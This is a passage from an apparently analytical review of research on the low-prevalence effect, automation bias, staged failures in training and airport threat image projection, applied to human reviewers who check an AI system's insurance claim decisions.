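The criterion rose sharply when targets were rare. The average effect was g = −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), where g is the difference between the conditions in standard deviations. The value is negative because Caruso and colleagues subtracted the low-prevalence value from the higher-prevalence one. This is a very large effect by the standards of psychology. Sensitivity did not change reliably (g = 0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37).

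The comparisons varied so much that Caruso and colleagues estimate a new study could find a criterion effect anywhere from −3.50 (very large) to −0.10 (negligible). They found no reliable difference between professionals and novices, or between types of image.

The average is probably too large. Shifts were bigger in smaller studies, as would happen if small studies with unremarkable results tended to stay unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the experiments are the likelier cause of this pattern. They also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying effects because the data were not available. The shift is probably still real, but the 1.8 estimate is too unreliable to base a staffing plan on.

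The sensitivity result is also less reassuring than it looks, because d′ assumes equal spreads, which X-ray images do not seem to have. Buser estimated that the spread for harmless bags is about 0.65 times that for bags with threats. If so, d′ rises as people require more evidence before reporting a threat, even if their ability is constant, so an unchanged d′ would mean that ability had fallen slightly. As an illustration, applying Buser's ratio to Fleck and Mitroff's figures gives a sensitivity about a tenth lower when tools are rare. Such a loss would make sense if people who quit early have looked at less of the image.

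### What people learn from feedback

Caruso and colleagues were mainly interested in feedback. In some experiments people learn after every display whether they were right, and in others they never do. The criterion shift was larger with feedback on every display, by almost one standard deviation, although the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that no target was present.

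Without feedback, people sometimes do the reverse. In 2018 David Levari and colleagues showed people dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people started to call purple ones blue. People judging whether research proposals were unethical did something similar. Levari and colleagues called this prevalence-induced concept change. A reviewer whose AI system no longer makes serious mistakes might likewise widen their idea of a fault and start sending back letters for awkward phrasing.

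In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) produced both patterns with the same task, searching for a letter T among Ls. With feedback, 106 people missed more targets when prevalence was 20% than when it was 80%. Without feedback, 98 people showed no reliable change in misses but raised more false alarms at the lower prevalence. Cox suggests that people who get no feedback and keep finding nothing begin to suspect that they are overlooking targets.

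The widening seems to be strongest when people judge single items along a continuous scale. In more realistic searches, withholding feedback has mostly just weakened or removed the rise in the criterion. Lyu and colleagues found this when they asked novices and experts to pick out abnormal blood cells, as did Song and Wolfe when they asked people to spot road hazards.

However, people can also learn that targets are rare without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave participants no feedback, but an on-screen message before each set of displays told them how common tools would be. Their miss rate was still three times as high at 2% prevalence as at 50%. This complicates the theory section's suggestion that operators should know the true error rate. Knowing it could help operators who believe errors are rarer than they are, but might make others less willing to report errors.

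Many operators get feedback that neither condition reproduces. The insurance reviewer hears about every mistaken rejection but hardly ever about a bad decision that went through. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with misleading feedback. When Kunar and colleagues exaggerated how many targets people had missed in a mammogram task, people became too ready to report cancer, reversing the usual effect. Hearing mostly about false alarms, as the reviewer does, would presumably make people more reluctant to report a target.

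### Errors rarer than one in a hundred

Most of the low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis had targets in 2–5% of displays. Few experimenters have gone below 1%, because participants would have to inspect too many items. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a person would have to inspect 50,000 items to encounter 50 errors. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, notes that a radiologist might read thousands of cases in a year but could not read that many in an afternoon.

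Extrapolating from the existing experiments to rarer targets is risky. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift grew roughly linearly with the difference in prevalence, by 0.054 standard deviations per percentage point. Prevalences of 1% and 0.1% differ by less than one percentage point, so extrapolating linearly gives almost no further shift. In signal detection theory, however, the best criterion depends on the logarithm of the odds, so it rises about as much between 1% and 0.1% as between 10% and 1%.

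The limited evidence favors a logarithmic relationship between how often an item appears and how often people detect it. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, found this relationship in results from a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. These frequencies are for each kind of illegal item, so a player who rarely saw one kind might see another much more often. The result therefore applies best to an operator who regularly catches one sort of error and almost never sees another.

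The tasks are also very different from most office work. *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes* (Paavola and Moore, 2025) describes the standard experiment as a series of still displays lasting about two seconds each, with targets defined by visible features. The participants are usually students in a single session who have little at stake and know what they are looking for, such as a tool or a letter T. An insurance reviewer, by contrast, may spend a minute on a decision and encounter a kind of error nobody has thought of.

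Slower work may suffer less from habitual key presses. Fleck and Mitroff said this of radiology, where a scan takes 30 to 90 seconds to read, and cited a laboratory study in which prevalence had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. The later results from Evans and colleagues suggest that prevalence can still affect slow, expert reading. Checking text for errors of reasoning is a different task, and the effect there could be much larger or smaller than in these experiments.

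### Remedies

People quit too early, but slowing them down doesn't always help. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues issued "speeding tickets" for very fast answers. People slowed down but kept missing rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff suggested that participants might simply have waited before starting to search. Forced delays may help in some tasks, and Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment in which the delays reduced the criterion shift.

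In 2010 Kunar, Rich and Wolfe split up the display, separating the search in space and in time, but people still missed rare targets. Drew and Williams reported in 2017 that giving people feedback on their eye movements during a search did not help. Wolfe concluded that most of the remedies tried in the laboratory "did not work", with short bursts of common targets as a promising exception.

Rewards have worked better. Hadjipanayi and colleagues found in 2023 that rewarding people for finding a target reduced the effect, which fits the theory that operators set their criterion partly by the consequences they face for a miss. Kunar and colleagues found that both intrinsic motivation and their misleading feedback improved results, but an employer who lied to reviewers about their misses could not expect them to believe it for long. In a 2021 experiment by Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips,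 having a second person read the same images also reduced misses.

Breaks and rotation mainly address the length of the watch, because errors are just as rare for an operator who has rested or just rotated in. They restored detection in Mackworth's clock test, and they made Buser's screeners less distressed but not more accurate. Students doing a similar X-ray task in 2019 also performed about equally well under different break schedules. Fleck and Mitroff prompted their participants to take a break every 200 displays, and those without a correction key still missed 31% of the rare tools.

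## Simulator experiments on automation that fails

The volunteers in the experiments on rare targets searched every display themselves. Most operators instead check a machine's work while doing other tasks. Psychologists reproduce this situation in simulators, where a person flies a simplified aircraft or runs a simplified plant. The person has several tasks at once, and an automated aid handles one of them. After the aid has worked properly for a while, it misses a fault or gives wrong advice, and the researchers record whether the person notices.

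### One task among several

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while a computer routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants had to catch themselves. The share it caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

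After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine caught substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed. But when monitoring the system was the only task, people caught malfunctions very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the routine's reliability was constant. So people could recognize a malfunction, and presumably missed it when they were busy with the steering or the fuel. (Mackworth's watchers had only one task and still got worse, but they were looking for a split-second jump over two hours.)

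Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency. The label is premature by Moray's standard, because it can be sensible to look away from a routine that mostly works when the steering needs constant attention. The results do suggest that how well people monitor a system depends heavily on their other tasks.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, compared people with and without an aid. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could give wrong instructions or miss an event, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

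Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
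|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which it was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the others, so a company that counted only correct responses would adopt it. But if a mistake on one of the other events does more than about 1.8 times the harm of a mistake on an ordinary event, the students would have done less harm without the aid.

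These students relied on the aid even though they underestimated it. They estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so they thought it failed about three times as often as it did. In signal detection theory, an operator who believes errors are common should object more readily, but that belief helps only if the operator looks at the gauges. Correcting operators' beliefs about the error rate may therefore do little for those who are too busy to check.

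### When the advice is wrong

Missing advice and wrong advice from an automated aid pose different problems for the operator. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared the two in participants diagnosing faults in a simulated environmental control process. After several trials in which the aid was perfect, it failed for the first time, giving one group no advice and another group wrong advice. A control group never had an aid.

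Both failures made people slower and less accurate than they had been with a working aid. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than losing the advice did, but people who lost the advice took longer. This makes sense, since wrong advice gives people an answer they would otherwise have to work out themselves. Wickens and colleagues recommend that an aid show when it is less confident. That would help with mistakes the aid makes when it is unsure, but not with those it makes confidently.

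Researchers in Berlin have measured how often people accept wrong advice from an automated aid and what they look at before accepting it. Their simulator, AutoCAMS, models a spacecraft's life-support system, which automatically keeps oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits. Occasionally a valve blocks or a sensor breaks. An alarm comes on, the aid proposes a diagnosis, and the person has to confirm it or choose a different repair. The person also has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears.

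The simulator hides the readings needed to check a diagnosis until the person clicks on them, then shows them for ten seconds, so the log contains every reading that each person opened. The researchers also worked out in advance which readings each diagnosis required. This partly answers Moray's objection, because they could compare what people checked with what they needed to check, instead of inferring complacency from a missed fault. However, this standard requires complete checking, which may not be worth the effort on every fault.

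Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students on this system. Fourteen always worked without an aid. The others worked in three groups of 14, each with a different aid. One aid only diagnosed faults, another also listed the actions to take, and the third carried out the repair once the student confirmed it. The aids gave 18 correct diagnoses over two hours, then a wrong one.

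When the aids were right, the students using them diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with about 91% for the students working alone. When the aids misdiagnosed a fault, 18 of the 42 students using them (43%) accepted the diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. Acceptance rates did not differ reliably with how much of the work the aid did (43%, 50% and 36% in the three groups).

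Only 7 of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had skipped part of the check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and the readings plainly contradicted the aid. Students who rejected the diagnosis spent longer than usual on each reading, as people do when something doesn't fit, while those who accepted it spent the same time as on any other fault.

Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had looked at the readings without noticing what they showed, so they ran a second experiment with 88 students. This time they stopped the simulation immediately after the decision and asked students what they had read. Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the readings, and four had opened them all but could not report them correctly. Three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis,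 although the flow they had looked at was much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid's diagnosis and accepted it anyway, and he could give no clear reason.

Nearly all of these errors were therefore failures of attention. The students had passed a test on diagnosing faults by hand, so they had the skill, and if they objected, they only had to find the right diagnosis themselves. The results also suggest that a log of opened files is weak evidence of checking. An insurance company could require its reviewer to open the policy file before approving a decision, and the reviewer could do so 400 times a day without taking in the contents.

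Trained professionals make similar errors. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots a decision aid for ice on the wings or tail. Pilots made better decisions with the aid than without it when its information was right, and worse ones when its information was wrong, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the wrong information. Wrong information did more harm when the aid also recommended what to do. In a later simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode and still made errors about which mode it was in.

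### Staging failures in training

The Berlin researchers also tested whether training could make people check more. They used staged failures, in which trainers make the system malfunction during training, where mistakes do no harm. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained some people with an aid that occasionally gave wrong diagnoses and others with an aid that was always right. Manzey and colleagues recount that trainees who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without checking them adequately. About a fifth of all the participants later followed a wrong diagnosis.

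Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tried the same approach with missed alarms. They told all 24 students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. In training, the aid failed to report two of the ten faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the other half. The trainers gave the first group feedback on the faults they had detected, to make sure they noticed both failures. All the students then ran the system for 100 minutes, with 14 faults. The aid handled most of these correctly, but it failed to report the tenth and the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

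The students who had experienced missed alarms kept a closer watch when nothing seemed wrong, opening about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 among the students who had received only the warning. The first time the aid missed a fault, 18% of the first group (about 2 of 11) failed to notice, compared with 80% of the second (about 8 of 10). The groups were small, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance.

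The training showed no benefit when students received the wrong diagnosis at the end. About 74% accepted it, in almost equal proportions in the two groups. An experiment of this size could easily miss a fall in acceptance from 80% to 50%, so the result doesn't prove that training on missed alarms has no effect on accepting wrong advice. But the groups' checking habits showed no sign of a difference either, as both had been opening about 60% of the readings relevant to each diagnosis before the wrong one.

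Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings on the first nine faults, while those who accepted it had opened 49%. A trainer might therefore be able to identify people who will miss an error by looking at how they check correct output.

### Learning to distrust one function

Bahner and colleagues compare their result with an earlier experiment in which the staged failures were wrong diagnoses. Trainees in that earlier experiment checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the system more often while the aid was silent. In both experiments, people became more careful about the function they had seen fail and treated the other function as before.

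A later experiment added a week's delay between training and testing. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours with one of three aids. One was fully reliable, one sometimes missed faults, and one detected every fault but sometimes misdiagnosed it. In the test, everyone encountered both missed faults and misdiagnoses. People who had trained with missed faults were very prone to accepting a wrong diagnosis. Overall, people made many more errors when the aid misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one.

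People who trained with an aid that sometimes missed faults, but was always right when it reported one, have good reason to watch the system while the aid is silent and to trust its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues regard this ability to distinguish reliable functions from unreliable ones as desirable, and it is preferable to general suspicion. But the next failure may be of a kind that the trainers did not stage.

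Muir and Moray found in 1996 that distrust of one part of a system could spread to another. It is unclear when this happens, so trainers should not rely on it. Bahner and colleagues advise trainers to stage failures of every function.

For the insurance reviewer, "function" would have to mean something narrower than the whole AI system. If a trainer staged only arithmetic errors, the reviewer might recheck every sum but never check whether the policy contains the clause the letter cites. The trainer would need examples of wrong sums, invented clauses, overlooked documents and valid claims that the system refused. It would also help to include many sound decisions, so that the reviewer learns to tell them from faulty ones instead of just objecting more often.

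### Warnings and experience

Warnings alone did little to prevent errors in these experiments. Skitka warned every student who had an aid, and most of them still followed wrong instructions. Bahner and colleagues also warned everyone, and four in five students with no other preparation missed the first fault the aid failed to report.

By the second missed alarm, however, the share of those students who failed to notice had fallen to 22%, almost the same as in the group with staged failures. They had apparently learned from a single failure on the job what the others had learned in training. Staging the failure lets operators learn this without first missing a real fault.

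The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues is a larger test of this. For half of the 88 students, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault, then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before making another mistake. The other half had the same sequence without the early failure. *Misuse of automation*, a 2010 conference paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, had already presented the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. The table gives the number of students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis.

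| Correct diagnoses beforehand | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both groups combined | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Overall, experiencing one earlier failure cut the error rate by more than three quarters, but the effect was barely statistically significant. An exact test on the combined figures gives a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual limit of 0.05. These experiments need many participants because each person can have only one first failure, so two hours of a student's work may yield a single yes-or-no result.

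The students with no earlier failure did no worse after a longer run of correct diagnoses. If anything, fewer of them accepted the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after 5, though the difference could easily be chance. The researchers had expected the opposite, on the theory that each correct diagnosis rewards people for checking less. Twenty diagnoses may be too few to test that theory, or people may settle into their checking habits very early.

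In the early failure, a student who accepted a wrong diagnosis soon found out, because the warning light stayed red after the repair. An insurance reviewer who approves a wrong claim decision may never find out, so trainers who stage failures for reviewers would have to reveal the missed errors afterwards.

### How long the effect lasts

In the same experiment, students' trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure, then recovered slowly over many correct diagnoses. Their checking did not decline as trust returned. Over the two hours, they opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% among students who had not seen a failure. The extra checking took no measurable additional time. Manzey and colleagues conclude that a failure affects people's behavior for longer than it affects their trust in the system.

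The error counts are less encouraging. Nearly all the benefit came from the short sessions, where there were 6 errors against 0. After 20 correct diagnoses, the count was 3 against 2. With 22 students in each group, there were too few to tell whether the protection had faded or chance hid it. Students could also keep checking while the checks become less useful, since some open all the readings without taking them in.

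The experiment with a week's delay suggests that some of what people learn in training lasts for days, including misplaced confidence in functions they have not seen fail. The differences in trust that training produced disappeared during the three-hour test. By then everyone had encountered new failures, which would have taught them something regardless of how they were trained.

If one claim decision in a thousand is wrong, the insurance reviewer handles about 1,000 correct decisions between errors. That is 50 times the longest run of correct diagnoses in the Berlin experiment. To make the effect last, an employer would probably have to repeat the staged failures or plant errors in live work, as airports do with test threats.

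### The 2010 review

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These conclusions seem to conflict with using staged failures to train operators. Yet Manzey had worked on both 2008 experiments with staged failures, and in 2012 he and his colleagues suggested experience of failures as a possible countermeasure.

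Much of the conflict depends on what counts as "practice" and "prevention". People have a reason to check an aid if they have seen it fail during practice. More practice with an aid that works gives them no such reason, and may teach them that checking is a waste of time. Prevention is also a high standard, which staged failures did not meet. Some students still missed the next fault that the aid didn't report, and most of those who had trained only on missed alarms accepted a wrong diagnosis.

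These experiments are consistent with the review on instructions, since their warnings worked about as badly as the review's findings imply. But the conclusion is too strong as a general claim that training doesn't help. Training on a particular kind of failure can substantially reduce errors when that kind occurs again, at least within the next few hours.

### Handing the task back for a while

Bainbridge suggested that operators could take manual control for a short period in each shift. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested a version of this. Over three 30-minute sessions, people steered and managed fuel while automation monitored the engines. They caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over monitoring the engines by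 hand for ten minutes. In another group, only the people who had been monitoring poorly took over. The control groups left the task to the automation throughout.

Both groups that had a manual period caught significantly more failures afterward. The benefit appeared in the remaining 40 minutes, so it is unclear whether the effect of one manual period would last a whole shift. Giving manual periods only to operators who monitor poorly would save time, but an employer would first need to know who was missing errors, which is hard to find out in live work.

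It is also unclear why the manual period helped. It may have refreshed people's knowledge of how a failing engine looks on the display, reminded them that engines do fail, or just given them a change of task. If the reminder helped, a staged failure might work as well and take less time, but if people needed the practice, they would have to do the task themselves.

The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues gives some evidence about the effect of practice on skill. At the end, all the students had to work without an aid. They had not become worse at diagnosing faults, even after two hours in which the aid had proposed every diagnosis, probably because they had exercised that skill by checking the aid's diagnoses. But the group whose aid had also carried out the repairs had become slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level steady by hand, while the groups that had continued to do this themselves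 had improved.

The insurance reviewer could decide a few claims each day before seeing the AI's decision. This would exercise the judgment that checking requires, and comparing the two decisions would reveal some errors. But it is a guess that half an hour with claim files would have an effect similar to that of ten minutes with engine gauges.

### From the simulator to the job

In the Berlin experiments, the overall share of students who accepted a wrong diagnosis ranged from about 13% to about 74%, even though the students were similar and used the same simulator. The direction of these results is therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage, and a company should not use one of these percentages to predict how many errors its own reviewers will miss.

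Most participants were students with a few hours of training. The experiments with pilots suggest that expertise does not remove automation bias. But the staged-failure results come from novices, who may learn more from a first failure than people who have seen many would learn from another. Results from students also do not always carry over to professionals. Researchers who tested qualified operators in realistic simulators found only weak support for the prediction that the more work automation normally does, the worse people cope when it fails. Critics replied that those tests had too few participants and measurement problems.

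A simulator also removes most reasons for keeping quiet. A student who rejects a diagnosis does not delay a colleague or have to explain five mistaken rejections from last month. It is therefore unsurprising that only one of the 11 students in the second experiment saw the contradiction and accepted the diagnosis anyway. That proportion could be much higher in a workplace, and staged failures might do little for operators who already notice errors but say nothing.

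Perhaps the biggest difference is that every AutoCAMS diagnosis had a right answer that students could check in under a minute. For most faults, two to four readings were enough. Even so, students checked less when it took more work. In the first experiment, they opened 97.6% of the necessary readings for the simplest faults but completed 91.1% of the steps for the hardest, which required them to adjust the system and watch the result. Students whose aid carried out the repairs were the most likely to skip those adjustments.

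van Paassen (2024) argues that operators will still need simulator training with automation failures when workplaces introduce AI. To stage a failure, though, trainers have to know how the system goes wrong and what it should have done. An insurer can easily build a training case around a clause that the policy doesn't contain. If the question is whether a driver took reasonable care, experienced reviewers may disagree about the answer, and the trainer would have to settle that before telling anyone that they had missed an error.

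## Planted errors in live work: experiments and airport records

An employer who plants errors in live work knows where they are and can count the ones an operator misses. Employers can rarely do this with natural errors, because they may never learn which ones got through. Planted errors also give operators something to find, which might keep them from demanding more and more evidence before they object. Airports have added fake weapons to X-ray images of real luggage for about two decades, so there are records of how the method works outside the laboratory.

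### Threat image projection

Airports call the method threat image projection. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe how it worked at one European airport between 2015 and 2019 in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. Each type of X-ray machine had a library of about 1,000 images of bombs, guns, knives and other forbidden items, each item shown from four angles. When a passenger's bag went through, the system sometimes merged one of these images into the picture of the bag at a random position, so a harmless suitcase could appear to contain a gun.

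When a screener suspected an item, they pressed a button, and the screen immediately showed whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener inspected the bag again without it, because finding a projected gun does not show that the rest of the bag is safe. If it wasn't, staff searched the bag by hand or tested it for traces of explosives. The system logged every projection as a hit or a miss.

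This airport projected an item into 2.9% of bags, within the usual range of 1–4%. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that, at many airports, EU rules require screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum to retrain and pass an image test before they go back to work. In the United States, managers check screeners' scores every month and send anyone below a secret target for retraining, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress.

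Airports use the projections to measure how well screeners detect threats, to train them through feedback, and to make threats more common, since real bombs almost never turn up. One scheme may not serve all three purposes equally well. Fakes that everyone spots are useless for measurement, but might still remind screeners to look for guns. A company that saved all its feedback for an annual review could measure its operators well, but they couldn't learn from the feedback until then.

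### Bursts and scattered probes

The 2007 paper by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which slowing people down failed, also tested whether extra targets help. As Chen and Howe (2016) recount in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, participants searched 1,000 X-ray images of baggage without feedback, and only 2% of the images contained a threat. Ten bursts of 40 images interrupted this search. Half the images in each burst contained a threat, and participants were told after each answer whether they were right. They missed no larger a share of the threats between the bursts than during them. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, this was the only one of seven remedies in the 2007 paper that improved the detection of rare targets, but false alarms also rose.

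This remedy added a lot of work. The bursts made up 400 of the 1,400 images, so more than a quarter of the bags people checked were there only to keep them alert.

Wolfe and other colleagues later tried something similar with 125 newly trained US airport screeners. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes five sets of X-rays, with threats rare in all but the fourth. The screeners did better when threats were common, and the improvement carried over to the fifth set, when threats were rare again. If everyone saw the sets in that order, practice could explain part of the improvement, although the screeners had already practiced on three sets. It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. Chen and Howe cite laboratory experiments in which the effect of a burst wore off within a few dozen images.

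Airports scatter their fake threats through the day instead of bunching them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. One display in ten contained a T. Some students also got 50 probes (displays with a known target, followed by feedback) scattered among 250 ordinary displays. Others got 50 extra displays in a single burst, half of them with a T. Both groups found more of the ordinary Ts than they did without the extra displays, and the gains were about equal.

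In the next experiment, 160 students searched for either a T or an O, and Becker and colleagues varied how many of the probes contained each letter. Students improved more at finding a letter the more often it appeared in the probes. When all the probes contained one letter, they did not get better at finding the other.

Wolfe's 2007 experiments had suggested the same thing. According to Chen and Howe, people found a rare tool more often when another tool was common, but a common water bottle did not help them find a rare gun. The staged failures in the Berlin simulator had a similarly narrow effect.

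Planted targets were also much more common in these experiments than at airports. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, scattered probes raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%, and two thirds of all targets were planted. An airport that projects items into 3% of bags adds far fewer targets, but the relative increase is very large because prevalence starts near zero. The experiments don't show whether the relative or the absolute increase matters.

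### Better detection or more objections?

Planted errors may make people better at finding errors or only more willing to report them. Becker and colleagues favor better detection because hits rose while false alarms stayed very rare, but a greater willingness to report could also produce this pattern. In an experiment with an eye tracker, probes raised the hit rate of 32 students from 68% to 76%. If false alarms had started at 1%, a greater willingness to report would have been enough to produce this gain while raising false alarms only to about 1.8%. That is one extra false alarm per person in about 120 displays without a target, which would be easy to miss in a small experiment.

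The eye movements are better evidence. Without probes, people missed 17.8% of the targets because they never looked at them, and with probes this fell to 12.5%. Misses in which people looked straight at the target but answered "absent" did not change reliably. People inspected about 17 of the 24 letters before giving up, with or without probes, but with probes they started with the letters that resembled the commonly planted target. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes mainly guide people's search toward the features of the planted targets.

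If people look at the same number of places but in a different order, they may pay more attention to the planted kind of error and less to other kinds. In the experiment with Ts and Os, people detected the letter that never appeared in the probes slightly less often, though the change could easily be due to chance.

Results from other tasks conflict. In Wolfe's 2007 experiment, bursts lowered the criterion and left sensitivity about the same. Bursts also raised sensitivity in the study of new screeners and in another where specialists looked for abnormal cervical cells. Chen and Howe suggest that bursts can restore sensitivity only in tasks where rarity has reduced it. This is plausible, but Caruso and colleagues found no reliable loss of sensitivity across the experiments they combined, so bursts may often have little sensitivity to restore.

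Chen and Howe expected planted targets to help in breast screening. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe asked whether the second reader's time would be better spent on catch trials, extra images that always contain a tumor. In their simulation, one person read each real image, plus about 71 catch trials for every 100 real images. This raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. Others then reviewed whatever the reader had flagged.

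In the first experiment, with letters hidden in visual noise, catch trials led people to report more targets, and there was weak evidence of better sensitivity. In the second, with blurred discs that looked more like tumors, false alarms almost tripled to around 20%, and sensitivity was about the same as with double reading. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

The result is limited evidence against catch trials, because the experiments compared them with double reading, a strong competitor, and not with a single reader who gets no catch trials. The experiments were also small, with only 14 first readers in each, and most participants were students. But the comparison is useful to a company that can afford only a second reviewer for some decisions or a large number of planted errors. These experiments give it no reason to choose the planted errors.

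### Does the feedback matter?

Finding planted errors could help because people learn from the feedback, or because errors seem more common. In their last experiment, Becker and colleagues gave 43 students feedback on the probes and gave 38 students probes that looked like any other display. Most of the probes contained one letter and the rest contained another. Both groups got better at detecting the letter planted more often, so feedback isn't necessary. Only the group with feedback got better at detecting the other letter, and just barely.

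Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, partly because students who received it had a higher overall hit rate (75% against 68%). But that comparison includes the blocks without probes, in which nobody got feedback, and the gap did not differ reliably between blocks. Some of the gap may exist only because better searchers happened to be in the feedback group. A stronger argument for feedback is that students without it missed about 30% of the probes, and a planted error can't make errors seem more common to someone who doesn't notice it.

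Feedback in bursts helps, but feedback on every display makes the low-prevalence effect worse. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people who get feedback only during the bursts use them to estimate how common targets are in general, and so overestimate it.

If misses depend on perceived rather than actual prevalence, an employer might reduce them by lying to operators. In one experiment, Schwark and colleagues gave false feedback on 20% of the displays without a target, telling participants they had missed one. The participants then missed fewer real targets but raised more false alarms. They also gained points for correct answers and lost points for mistakes, so the false feedback may not have been the only cause.

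In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar and colleagues report a mammogram experiment that used false feedback and no points. After each block, some participants read that most people miss 20% of cancers but that they were missing about 40%. This exaggeration made them readier to report cancer and they missed fewer, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Telling others that they were missing only about 16% had no effect. When a second experiment exaggerated both misses and false alarms, misses did not fall, and false alarms rose despite the feedback.

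False feedback therefore seems to change people's willingness to report a target but not their ability to find one. Planted errors let an employer give the same kind of feedback truthfully. For example, a note that the insurance reviewer approved 8 of last month's 40 planted errors would balance the complaints about mistaken rejections.

### Fake guns that look fake

Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 projected images from the airport where they worked. The researchers had deliberately oversampled missed images, and after they corrected for this, 34% had a visible artifact or showed an unrealistic scenario. The artifacts were mainly positioning errors, such as a weapon that cut through the heel of a shoe or floated at an angle above neatly packed clothes. The unrealistic scenarios included guns lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put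 one.

The airport's average hit rate was 88%. If screeners had caught every unrealistic image, their hit rate on the others would have been about 82%. The true figure is probably between the two, since people can miss an odd-looking gun too. A more serious risk is that screeners learn to search for artifacts instead of weapons, and so improve their scores without getting better at finding real threats.

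Most of the images that screeners found fault with showed loose items in trays. Screeners faulted 65% of the images in which the system had projected a threat among shoes, jackets and laptops, but only 8% of those in which the threat was inside a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues still consider the method useful, since about two thirds of the images looked realistic. Choosing where to project the threats would fix much of the problem.

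The best test of such scores is whether they predict how well screeners find real objects. Airports run covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a real weapon or an imitation bomb through the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues compared the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests with the same screeners' scores on projected images and found that screeners with higher scores did better in the tests. For an average screener with a 79% chance of finding the object, a score one standard deviation higher corresponds to a chance of about 85%.

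So the scores indicate which screeners are better at the job, but they are less reliable as absolute figures. Screeners caught a smaller share of the objects in covert tests than of the projected ones, and Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who finds 90% of projected objects should not be expected to find 90% of real threats.

It is harder to establish whether the projections make screeners better. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. But airports that adopt a new system may differ in other ways, such as management or training. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, hit rates on projected images rose over four years. The screeners may have become more skilled or come to recognize the images in the library. The airport replaced at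 least 10% of the images each year, which would leave many in use for a long time.

### How much a score can show

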